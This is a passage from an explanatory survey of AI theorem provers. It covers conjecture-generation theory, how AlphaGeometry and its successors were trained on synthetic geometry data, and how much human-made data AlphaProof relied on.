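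The conjectures helped mainly because the prover could solve them. Dong and Ma stopped the Isabelle experiment to look at the unsolved LeanWorkbook statements, which gave the 131 correct proofs mentioned earlier. At that point, the prover was solving at least 47% of the conjectures.

STP's advantage is smaller on problems outside its training set. It solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems within 3,200 attempts, while a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 trained by ordinary reinforcement learning solved 54.9%. On ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, the figures were 23.9% and 22.0%. Dong and Ma also retrained the final model with and without the proofs of its conjectures, and including them added only 2 to 3 percentage points on these tests. This suggests that the conjectures helped more by leading the model to proofs of LeanWorkbook's harder statements than by teaching it directly.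 Other methods have since produced far higher scores, for example in Goedel-Prover-V2-8B.

A language model can also propose and prove theorems in a loop that isn't meant to train it. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes such a loop, where the model learns from earlier proofs in its prompt. The loop rediscovered a research-level theorem, which is impressive for a system that chooses its own problems, but the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, which may have included that theorem or something close to it. The paper also names deeper and more insightful conjectures as the main thing to improve, so extensive knowledge of human mathematics doesn't automatically enable a model to pose good conjectures.

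The three systems that train on their own problems had very different amounts of help:

| Human input | Adversarial game | Minimo | STP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Library and tactics | None | No library; many axioms marked for forward or backward use | Mathlib and Lean's tactics |
| Problem statements | None | None | About 89,000 from LeanWorkbook, plus two smaller sets |
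| Proofs | None | None | Proofs from Mathlib, and those the base model had learned from |
| General text | None | None | Yes, through the base model |

The systems without human problems were small, and the only system that ran at scale used human problems to keep its conjecturer from drifting. We therefore don't know whether, with more computing power, a conjecturer that starts from scratch would drift further or eventually find a better strategy than lengthening its statements.

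### Could the supply of theorems keep growing?

Chen and Li approached this question mathematically. They picture all theorems as points in a graph, and draw an edge between two theorems only if every prover of the kind under study does about equally well on both. The conjecturer starts from a theorem and moves to one of its neighbours at random, which makes it a random walk. Their result depends on five assumptions:

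- Developers have a starting supply of theorems with known proofs, such as school mathematics.
- If they train a prover on enough theorems with known proofs, it will prove nearly all theorems of that kind with a success rate of at least p. The share on which it falls short is at most ε.
- A prover's success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The conjecturer can find the neighbours of any theorem.
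- There are infinitely many theorems, each with finitely many neighbours, and every finite set of theorems has plenty of edges leading out of it.

Suppose p is 0.5. After training, the prover succeeds at least half the time on nearly all the theorems it has practised. It then succeeds at least a quarter of the time on nearly all the neighbours that the conjecturer proposes. In 16 attempts at such a neighbour, it has at most about a 1% chance of finding no proof. The neighbours and their proofs become the next round's training data, and the prover's success rate on them rises to at least a half. The conjecturer then proposes neighbours of these theorems, and the process repeats.

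How quickly the prover's knowledge expands depends on the last assumption. For the simplest random walk, in which the conjecturer picks each neighbour with equal probability, it requires a constant κ such that every finite set A of theorems satisfies:

```
total number of neighbours, counted for each theorem in A  ≤  κ × number of edges leaving A
```

In a graph that branches like a tree, where each theorem has three neighbours, a connected set of n theorems has a total of 3n neighbours and n + 2 edges leading out, so κ = 3 is enough for any n. If the theorems instead form a single line, a stretch of n theorems has a total of 2n neighbours but only two edges leading out, so no constant κ is enough for every n. A prover could roughly double the number of theorems it has reached with each step through the tree, but would gain only two per step along the line.

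If all five assumptions hold, Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems that the prover can prove after t rounds is very likely to be at least

```
C × ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)
```

where C depends on the starting theorems. This grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). For the tree, where κ = 3, an ε of 1% guarantees growth of about 10% per round, which doubles the total in seven or eight rounds. If κ is 10, the prover must fall short on fewer than one theorem in 200, and even with an ε of 0.1% the guaranteed total takes about 86 rounds to double. The guarantee is a minimum, so actual growth could be faster.

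A prover can achieve this kind of growth without learning much mathematics, since ever longer sums would count. Chen and Li therefore also measure diversity. Take a theorem from the training data, let it wander τ random steps through the graph, and see how widely it might end up. If μ is the distribution of training theorems, P describes one random step, and π(x) is the share of time that a very long walk would spend at theorem x, then

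```
diversity = 1 / Σ_x ( (μPᵗᵃᵘ)(x)² / π(x) )
```

Suppose a long walk would visit all theorems equally often. If τ steps from the training data are equally likely to end at any theorem, the diversity is 1. If they can end at only half the theorems, each with equal probability, it is 0.5. If two provers know the same number of theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over several areas has more unsolved theorems within a few steps of something it can prove than the one that knows only variations on a single idea.

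Chen and Li use this measure to design a better conjecturer, which is more likely to move to neighbours that lead to different parts of the graph. They analyse a graph of tightly connected clusters with a few links between them. If each cluster has 100 theorems and each theorem has 3 links to other clusters, a random walk leaves its cluster on about 3% of its steps, while their conjecturer leaves on about 75%.

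Chen and Li report no experiments, so nobody has tested whether Lean's theorems satisfy these assumptions. The one about edges leading out of every set seems the most doubtful. They acknowledge that it fails for graphs made of poorly connected clusters, and mathematics may well be like that, with many variations on each topic and few routes between topics. It also fails in one of their examples, a relative of the hash problem, where each theorem states that some power of a number g equals a given target, and the proof is the exponent. Multiplying the target by g produces a neighbour that is just as easy, because its exponent is one larger. But these theorems form a single loop, so a prover that starts with a few of them would spread along it very slowly.

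The second and third assumptions are in tension. To keep learning an exponentially growing set of theorems, a prover must be very flexible. But a very flexible prover could memorise the proof of one theorem and still fail on a neighbouring one, which the third assumption rules out. A network of fixed size would presumably also run out of capacity eventually.

Finding a theorem's neighbours, which the conjecturer is assumed to be able to do, is also hard in general. Changing a target by a factor of g is easy, but for Lean theorems in general, the closest thing anyone has tried is a pretrained model like STP's, which learned from human mathematics what a related theorem looks like.

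Chen and Li name two limitations of their conjecturer. It doesn't adapt to what is hard for the current prover, whereas the conjecturers in Minimo and STP learn to do so. It also works from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine the theorems that X implies Y and that Y implies Z to conjecture that X implies Z.

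## How did geometry provers reach olympiad level on synthetic data?

In plane geometry, a program can produce useful practice problems without learning how to pose them. AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind introduced in January 2024, draws random figures, works out what is true of each one and learns from the results. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The average gold medallist's marks are equivalent to solving 25.9. Its neural network started from random weights and trained on no human problems, human proofs or ordinary text.

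Many geometry proofs need an auxiliary construction, a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that purely symbolic deduction can't introduce new objects. Human proofs could have taught a network which points to add, but very few geometry proofs existed in Lean and similar languages. AlphaGeometry trains on synthetic examples instead, and one small figure is enough to show how it gets them.

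### From a random figure to a training example

First, the program builds a random figure by choosing construction actions one at a time. Suppose it draws a triangle ABC with AB = AC, then adds D, the midpoint of BC, and E, the midpoint of AB. Each action defines new points in terms of existing ones, so the assumptions can't contradict each other.

Next, a deduction engine applies its rules to the figure until it finds nothing new. The resulting set of facts is the deduction closure. Assume for this example that the engine can recognise congruent triangles but has no ready-made rule for isosceles ones. It then finds these facts, among others:

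| Number | Fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB = AC | Built into the figure |
| 2 | BD = DC | D is the midpoint of BC |
| 3 | B, D and C lie on one line | D is the midpoint of BC |
| 4 | AE = EB | E is the midpoint of AB |
| 5 | Triangles ABD and ACD are congruent | Facts 1 and 2, and the shared side AD |
| 6 | AD is perpendicular to BC | Facts 3 and 5 |
| 7 | ∠ABC = ∠ACB | Facts 3 and 5 |

The program then traces each fact back to the assumptions it depends on. Fact 7 depends on facts 3 and 5, which depend only on AB = AC and the choice of D. The proof doesn't use the point E, so the program drops it and keeps the rest as a theorem with a proof.

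Finally, the program compares the points used in the proof with the points needed to state the conclusion. The proof of fact 7 uses A, B, C and D, but the statement needs only A, B and C, so the program moves D out of the assumptions and into the proof as an auxiliary construction. The training problem is now to prove that ∠ABC = ∠ACB in a triangle with AB = AC, and its solution constructs the midpoint D of BC and continues as in the table. Fact 6 mentions D, so D stays in its statement and its proof is pure deduction.

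The program starts with D and later leaves it out of the problem, which is much easier than having to think of D when given only the triangle, as a student must. Purgał and Kaliszyk's adversary also produces a theorem together with its proof, but AlphaGeometry's procedure involves no learning and no opponent.

The traceback may produce a proof that uses unnecessary points. The program therefore removes different subsets of the auxiliary points and reruns the engine on what is left. If the engine still reaches the conclusion, the proof doesn't need the removed points. Trinh and colleagues found that without this check, many synthetic proofs contained pointless constructions.

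The engine has two parts. A deductive database applies rules of the form "if these relations hold, then so does this one". The other part does algebra, because olympiad proofs often require adding up angles or comparing ratios. It writes every equality as a linear equation and solves the equations together. For example, if a, b, c and d are distances with a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then b and d are both halfway between a and c, so b = d. Taking logarithms turns ratio equalities such as AB/CD = EF/GH into linear equations too. The two parts take turns, each using what the other has found, until neither finds anything more.

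Trinh and colleagues ran this procedure on 100,000 processors for 72 hours, sampling nearly a billion sets of assumptions. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained auxiliary constructions. None of the 30 test problems was among the 100 million theorems.

Most of the theorems were easy. Only about 0.05% of the 100 million proofs, or about 50,000, were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for a test problem. Minimo and STP had to steer their conjecturers towards difficult statements, but AlphaGeometry could sample at random because its sample was large enough to include many hard theorems.

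### The proving loop

The language model has 151 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It first trained on all 100 million proofs, then on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions. When AlphaGeometry attempts a problem, the engine first deduces everything it can. If this doesn't prove the theorem, the model writes one construction, such as "construct X so that ABCX is a parallelogram". The engine adds the new point and deduces again, and the two alternate until they find a proof or reach the limit on rounds.

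In the isosceles example, the engine would fail with only the triangle, the model would suggest the midpoint of BC, and the engine would then finish the proof. Harder problems may need several added points, so the system runs a beam search, which keeps many partial solutions and extends those the model rates most likely. AlphaGeometry kept 512 partial solutions, generated 32 continuations of each, and ran for up to 16 rounds.

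| Method | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deductive database alone | 7 |
| Deductive database and algebra | 14 |
| The same, with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same, with human-designed rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solved 14 problems, and the model's constructions allowed it to solve 11 more. When GPT-4, a general model trained on a vast amount of human text, was prompted to suggest points for the same engine, it added only one problem to the engine's 14. Trinh and colleagues estimated the human averages by converting partial marks into fractions of a problem, so a comparison with medallists is only approximate.

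AlphaGeometry's performance fell surprisingly little when it had fewer resources. It still solved 21 problems with a fifth of the training data, when its search kept 8 partial solutions instead of 512, or with only two rounds of constructions. It also solved 21 when the model skipped the first phase of training and was trained only on proofs with auxiliary constructions. Learning to imitate the engine's deductions in that phase evidently helped the model judge which points the engine could use.

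The traceback can also show that a solved problem has an unnecessary assumption. One translated problem from IMO 2004 included the assumption that a point O was the midpoint of a side. AlphaGeometry's proof never used this, so the theorem also holds for other positions of O.

### What people still supplied

AlphaGeometry's training data contained no problems, proofs or general text written by people. Its language model has a vocabulary of just 757 entries and was trained only on synthetic geometry, so it can hardly have learned anything about people. But AlphaGeometry's developers supplied a lot of human knowledge in other forms.

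Most of this knowledge is in the engine. AlphaGeometry builds on 75 deduction rules that Shang-Ching Chou and colleagues compiled for an earlier geometry prover. The rules deal with similar triangles and points on a circle, far above the level of geometry's axioms. Humans also contributed the algebra, which doubled the engine's score from 7 to 14 before any learning.

People had also designed the geometry language, which can state only certain kinds of problem. It cannot express geometric inequalities or combinatorial geometry problems. Trinh and colleagues translated 75% of the IMO's non-combinatorial geometry problems since 2000 into it by hand, and these became the 30 test problems. *Newclid* (2024), which presents a reworked version of the software, describes AlphaGeometry as running without human help only after this translation. Human contestants have to interpret the original wording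 themselves.

The random sampling also draws on human experience. Besides simple actions, the sampler can take a triangle's centroid, or the centre of a circle that touches one side and the extensions of the other two. Mathematicians have found these points interesting over two thousand years. Trinh and colleagues say such actions helped the program rediscover some fairly complex known theorems. A sampler that had to build the centroid from simpler actions would presumably have needed far more figures to find those theorems.

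### AlphaGeometry2 and the value of pretraining

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) improved almost every part of the system. They extended its language to cover moving points, linear equations between angles or lengths, and problems that ask for a value. The language can express 88% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The rest involve inequalities, non-linear equations, three dimensions or a variable number of points.

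The new engine can also reason about two names for the same point, which allows a common olympiad trick. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to show that X lies on a circle. The model can construct X′, where line a meets the circle. If the engine shows that X′ also lies on b, then X′ is the point where a and b meet, which is X, so X lies on the circle. A new implementation cut the engine's average running time on 25 difficult problems from nearly 20 minutes to under 4 seconds.

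AlphaGeometry2 trained on a larger set of about 300 million theorems, generated from random figures up to twice as large as its predecessor's, and half of the proofs contained auxiliary constructions. It runs several differently configured searches with different models instead of a single beam search. When one search proves a fact about the original figure, it shares the fact with the others.

AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 problems that Chervonyi and colleagues made from the IMO's geometry questions of 2000–2024. The original system solved 27, and the average gold medallist solved 40.9. The engine alone solved 16. AlphaGeometry2 also solved 20 of 30 problems taken from the hardest that experts had proposed for the IMO but that were never used.

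Chervonyi and colleagues also tested whether a geometry prover benefits from human text. They trained two models with 3.3 billion parameters on the synthetic geometry. One was a version of Gemini that had already trained on public mathematics datasets, and the other began from random weights. The pretrained model made better predictions at first, but the two converged after 200 billion tokens and did equally well on the 50 problems.

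Pretraining did help in one way. The two models suggested slightly different points, so the combined search solved more problems than either alone. The score of 42 comes from a system that combines several models, not from a prover trained purely from scratch.

This is some of the best evidence that a strong prover can do without general text, because it compares the two kinds of training directly. But text had little to add to this task, since the model only has to name useful points in a tiny language and had 300 million examples of doing so. Chervonyi and colleagues also translated the training data into English and got the same results, which suggests that the content of the data matters much more than its form.

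People still helped prepare the problems. After Chervonyi and colleagues translated a few dozen into formal language by hand as examples, Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems they tried. A separate program drew the figures for 43 of the 44, a step that had also required human help. The translator has to process ordinary language even if the prover doesn't, so a fully automatic system would include at least one component with knowledge of the outside world.

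### How much does the neural network contribute?

Geometry had strong automatic methods before neural networks, and researchers soon found that AlphaGeometry's comparisons had understated their strength. The best known of these, Wu's method, turns a figure into polynomial equations. For example, it can prove that in a triangle with AB = AC, the line from A to the midpoint D of BC is perpendicular to BC. We can place B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y). Then AB = AC means that x² + y² = (x − 2)² + y², which simplifies to 4x − 4 = 0. D is at (1, 0), so AD is perpendicular to BC exactly when 2x − 2 = 0. This equation is half of the first, so it must also hold. The method doesn't require anyone to think of an auxiliary point, but the polynomials for harder problems can become too large to handle.

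Trinh and colleagues credited Wu's method with 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 15 with it using different software, even though four of the 30 couldn't be entered into that software. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. They then combined Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine, leaving out the language model, and solved 21 problems without any learning, close to the average silver medallist's 22.9. Wu's method alone also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not, so the two together reached 27.

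Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the network with simple rules. They first added random points to each figure and ran their own fast deduction engine. This method solved 25 of the 30 problems, the same as AlphaGeometry's reported score.

Random points may work well because a short list of constructions covers many problems. A figure with ten points has only 45 possible midpoints. An engine that takes about two seconds per attempt can try them all in a minute and a half. But the number of combinations grows quickly with each added point, so problems that need several unusual points remain hard.

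Duan and colleagues' full system, HAGeo, is more selective about the points it adds. It draws the figure with numerical coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. It chooses at random among the points it finds, adds up to six rounds of them and runs the engine. With 4,096 attempts per problem and no neural network, it solved 28 of the 30.

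They also built a harder test of 409 problems, graded by difficulty from 1 to 7. Here HAGeo and the random method each had 2,048 attempts per problem:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

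The table isn't a fair test of the network, because Duan and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry with a beam of 16 instead of 512 to fit the time limit on their machine. They also used its original engine, which is about 20 times slower than theirs and can't handle two names for the same point. A fair test would run a trained network, random points and HAGeo's rules on the same engine, with the same number of attempts. Still, AlphaGeometry's first results clearly overstated what the network added, because the human-designed rules it beat by 25 to 18 were far from the best available.

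Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, so they count 24 solved problems. The solution to the first problem of IMO 2020 assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. AlphaGeometry has no small kernel like Lean's to recheck finished proofs, so anyone who relies on them has to trust the whole engine. Duan and colleagues had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

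### TongGeometry and later systems

*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced TongGeometry, a system that generates data by searching through possible figures, guided by statistics from 196 human-written olympiad problems. In 30 days on 10,368 processor cores, it produced 6.7 billion theorems that require auxiliary constructions, 4.1 billion of them symmetric. People look for symmetry in a good problem, and AlphaGeometry's random figures rarely have it.

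TongGeometry is closer to AlphaZero's design than AlphaGeometry is, because it uses a policy model to suggest constructions and a value model to estimate how many steps remain. Both are pretrained language models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the synthetic theorems. TongGeometry solved all 30 problems, each within 38 minutes on a machine with 32 cores and one consumer graphics card. Without the value model it solved 28, and its engine alone solved 18. On a second test, it solved 183 of 225 problems and AlphaGeometry solved 102, but Zhang and colleagues drew this test from the problems that had supplied the statistics.

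They also submitted ten of its theorems to two competitions. One became the only geometry problem in the Beijing round of a Chinese national contest, and two made the shortlist of an American one. No conjecturer in the previous section produced as good a sign of quality. But the program couldn't identify which of its billions of theorems were worth proposing, so Zhang and colleagues wrote scoring rules to filter them, and two experienced competitors then examined a batch by hand.

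Most later systems also start from pretrained models:

- ByteDance's Seed-Geometry, which *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes, is a redesigned TongGeometry that ByteDance used at IMO 2025. Its language packs long sequences of ruler-and-compass steps into single actions.
- Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GenesisGeo*, trained a model on a million synthetic problems with diagrams as well as text. It solved 29 of the 30 IMO problems and 278 of Duan and colleagues' 409, compared with 287 for HAGeo at its largest budget.
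- InternGeometry, the subject of *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a language-model agent. It solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems with only 13,000 training examples, about 0.004% of what AlphaGeometry2 used.
- *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports fine-tuning a mathematical language model on 100,000 synthetic problems. Prompting general models to suggest points, without such training, gave only modest gains and mostly solved problems that need at most one construction.

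InternGeometry suggests that human text mainly reduces the amount of synthetic data needed, which fits AlphaGeometry2's finding that a pretrained model starts ahead but loses its lead. But human text may do more than that. InternGeometry solved some problems that AlphaGeometry2 didn't, and Chervonyi and colleagues had attributed two of those failures to techniques missing from their engine, such as inversion. They thought solving these problems without those techniques would take longer proofs and more auxiliary points.

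General systems can now also solve olympiad problems without a geometry engine. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached gold-medal level at IMO 2025 with proofs in ordinary language, each earning full marks on five problems. A developer who only wants olympiad solutions no longer needs a specialised prover. AlphaGeometry's approach still matters for building a prover with as little knowledge as possible outside geometry.

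### Why geometry suits the method

The method works in geometry partly because the engine can finish deducing everything its rules allow, usually in seconds. Once the points in a figure are fixed, only finitely many statements are possible. Ten points, for example, give 45 segments, 120 sets of three points that might lie on a line, and 210 sets of four that might lie on a circle. In arithmetic, by contrast, a program that derives every consequence of the axioms never finishes.

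Statements about equalities in geometry are also decidable, which means that a fixed procedure, such as Wu's method, can in principle determine whether any of them is true. No procedure can do this for all statements about whole numbers. Decidability means that fast conventional methods, as well as learning, can solve hard geometry problems, though the computation for an olympiad problem may still be too large.

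The original AlphaGeometry also uses a small language, which describes figures with nine basic relations, such as "these three points lie on a line". A network that starts from random weights can learn to write valid constructions in this language from synthetic examples alone, whereas a prover that writes Lean tactics has unlimited expressions to choose from.

True statements are also easy to generate in geometry. Any figure a program can draw gives a consistent set of assumptions, and the program can quickly rule out most false claims about the figure by measuring it. Unlike most theorems produced by random deduction in logic or arithmetic, those generated this way are often the kind people pose, because olympiad problems mostly ask about the same few relations.

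Trinh and colleagues list four things needed to apply the method to another field: a formal version of the field's objects and definitions, a way to sample random assumptions, an engine that deduces consequences, and a traceback procedure for that engine. They say combinatorics is difficult because its formalisation is at an early stage. They also note that building a powerful engine takes deep expertise in the field, so people have to supply a new set of rules for each one.

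Algebraic inequalities are a more natural candidate. Trinh and colleagues compared an inequality proof from IMO 1964 with a geometry proof line by line and found that both fitted their framework. *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (2024) pursued this idea using synthetic theorems. Two gold medallists and a silver medallist from national olympiads evaluated the theorems.

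Inequalities share some of geometry's advantages. The language is compact, and Alfred Tarski showed in the mid-twentieth century that statements about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers are decidable. The missing idea in a proof also resembles an auxiliary point. To prove that a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca, for example, it helps to start from (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)² ≥ 0, which doesn't appear in the problem. Expanding and halving this gives the result.

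Deduction from an inequality doesn't stop by itself. From a ≥ b, a program can derive a + 1 ≥ b + 1, a + 2 ≥ b + 2 and so on, so somebody has to decide which consequences to keep. There are also more kinds of helpful expressions to choose from than the midpoints and intersections used in geometry. Other parts of mathematics differ even more from geometry, because a proof may need a new lemma or definition rather than another object of a familiar kind.

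Even within geometry, the human-made language limits these provers. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) describes AlphaGeometry's language as a specialist's tool and builds on an earlier proposal for a logic that would work across several fields. *Euclean* (2026) instead provides 177,597 geometry problems in Lean, a general proof assistant. Lean's kernel could catch an error like the one in AlphaGeometry's proof of an IMO 2020 problem. But a prover that works in Lean without the specialised engine loses the finite closure and the short list of constructions that made training from scratch possible.

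## How much human data do the strongest formal provers still use?

AlphaGeometry's network could start from random weights because geometry has a compact language and an engine that finishes its deductions. Lean has neither, and the strongest Lean provers use all five human inputs. The best documented is AlphaProof, DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero to Lean. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO, a silver-medal standard. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published sixteen months later, describes the full method, including what people supplied at each stage.

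### An earlier prover from OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried much of AlphaProof's plan on a smaller scale. The prover in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* was a language model with 774 million parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of general web pages, then on 72 billion tokens from a collection called WebMath, and then on human proofs from Mathlib. Eight rounds of expert iteration on about 25,000 Mathlib statements then raised its success rate on held-out Mathlib theorems from 56.3% to 62.6%, with one attempt at each.

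For competition problems, OpenAI's researchers collected practice statements by hand, and the hardest were similar to those in the miniF2F benchmark. OpenAI reports that after eight rounds of training the prover scored 41.2% on miniF2F, up from a previous best of 29.3%. Hubert and colleagues report that it scored 36.6% on the benchmark's test problems.

One of its proofs shows what the language model contributed. The problem is to show that, for whole numbers n of at least 9, this expression is a perfect square:

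```
((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n!
```

To prove in Lean that an expression is a perfect square, the prover has to name the number whose square it is. The model wrote `use n + 1`, and ordinary tactics confirmed that the expression equals (n + 2)(n + 1) − (n + 1), which is (n + 1)². TacticZero couldn't have done this because it couldn't write new expressions. OpenAI says that only a neural language model can write them.

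The prover's weak point was its supply of statements, which people had to collect. The paper suggested that machine translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements might eventually provide more, and DeepMind used this approach.

### How AlphaProof trained

AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, going over them roughly 50 times. Hubert and colleagues removed all Lean code from this data so that the network couldn't memorise formal proofs of the test problems. But they also say that the pretraining drew on a broad web corpus, which might have contained discussions of old competition problems in ordinary language. The pretraining data therefore included general text, even if most of the data was technical.

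The network then learned to imitate human proofs from about 300,000 pairs in Mathlib, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic a person applied to it. The tactics totaled about 5 million tokens, about 1/60,000 of the pretraining material. The network also learned to estimate how many steps a proof still needed.

DeepMind produced practice problems by autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean and explained their reasoning for about 50. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, wrote explanations for more of them, which gave about 7,000 training examples. DeepMind trained a version of Gemini on these and had it translate problems that already had a trusted Lean version. A weak version of AlphaProof then tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the trusted one.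 The translations it proved equivalent were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, writing several versions of each. Human judges accepted its translations for 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. But a wrong translation can still be a useful exercise for the prover. For example, if the translation of "every prime greater than 2 is odd" leaves out "greater than 2", the statement becomes false, and the prover can disprove it by giving 2 as a counterexample.

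In the main phase of training, a program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker selects statements for the network to prove half the time and disprove the other half. It gives priority to statements that the network has rarely tried or solves only some of the time. Statements still unsolved after eight attempts get a tenth of that priority, and those that the network has proved twelve times in a row get a thousandth. The matchmaker never repeats a statement that the network has disproved. The budget for an attempt starts at 250 search simulations and grows by 17% for every recent failure on the same statement, up to 16,000.

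The search works much as in earlier provers that adapt AlphaZero, but it relies heavily on the network's prior training. When the search first reaches a goal, it gets six tactics from the network. With the settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, it gets six more only after about 2,150 visits to that goal. A network that had never seen a Lean tactic would therefore give the search almost no usable tactics.

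AlphaProof learns from its own attempts only when they end in a proof or disproof. These attempts make up 90% of each training batch, and the other 10% still comes from the human proofs in Mathlib. The main phase ran for about a million steps with 4,096 examples in each, so the network must have trained on each human example nearly 1,400 times in that phase, compared with about seven times in the stage meant for imitation.

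For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can also train on the problem itself, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini uses 791 example pairs of a problem and a variant to write variants of the hard problem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. It then generates more from the promising variants, over up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. The network repeats its main training loop on these variants and the original problem. This resembles STP's conjecturer, but every new statement is meant to help prove one particular theorem.

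### What each input added

A TPU is a Google chip for machine learning, and a TPU-day is the work one chip does in a day. This is what people supplied at each stage and what the stage cost:

| Stage | Main human inputs | TPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text: 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | Not given |
| Imitation | Proofs: 300,000 steps from Mathlib | About 10 |
| Translation | Problem statements: about 1 million, plus 2,500 expert translations; general text through Gemini | About 100,000 |
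| Main practice | Problem statements: the 80 million translations and about 3,500 that people formalised; proofs in 10% of each batch | About 80,000 |
| Practice on variants | General text through Gemini; 791 example variants; some Mathlib proofs | 50 to 500 per problem |

AlphaProof also had access to Lean's logical rules, Mathlib and its tactics when proving theorems. DeepMind added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics of its own.

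AlphaProof's proof of a problem from IMO 2020 shows how much it relies on the library and tactics. The problem is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 when a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. The proof has two main steps. It first applies Mathlib's weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, with the four numbers as their own weights, to get aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². It then calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that proves polynomial inequalities, with a few cubes as hints. AlphaProof had to find the right theorem, weights and hints, but people had already proved the theorem and written the program that did the algebra.

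Hubert and colleagues measured AlphaProof on miniF2F, on 258 past IMO problems that weren't about geometry, and on 189 Putnam problems:

| Prover and average computing time per problem | miniF2F test | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
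| AlphaProof with variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof with variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The miniF2F scores aren't strictly comparable, because DeepMind corrected faulty problems in its copy. The gap on the Putnam problems is too wide for such details to matter.

The success rate on unseen problems rose throughout the main phase, starting from the level the network had reached by imitation alone. The finished network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search. Practice on variants raised the score about 15 percentage points above what 12 TPU-hours of search achieved, but it used up to 1,000 times as much computing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variants themselves.

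None of these experiments measures what pretraining or the human proofs contributed, because every version Hubert and colleagues compare starts from the same pretrained network, which had already been trained to imitate Mathlib proofs. They call pretraining "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller formal datasets, a judgement that is reasonable but not based on a test.

AlphaProof may have done worse in subjects where it had fewer good problem statements to practise on. The translator succeeded on 81.3% of the sampled IMO problems in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics. AlphaProof's best scores in these subjects were 72.6%, 75.7% and 20.3%. But combinatorics is also difficult to express in Lean, and its proofs may be harder to find, so the pattern is only suggestive.

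### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the organisers released the IMO 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. By the end of the first day, they still hadn't managed to translate one of the combinatorics problems. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

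Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that …". Gemini suggested 500 answers to each, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% for another within ten minutes of search each, but only 7% for the hardest problem. It then spent two to three days training on variants of each problem, and proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem. Only five human contestants solved the hardest of the three. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems.

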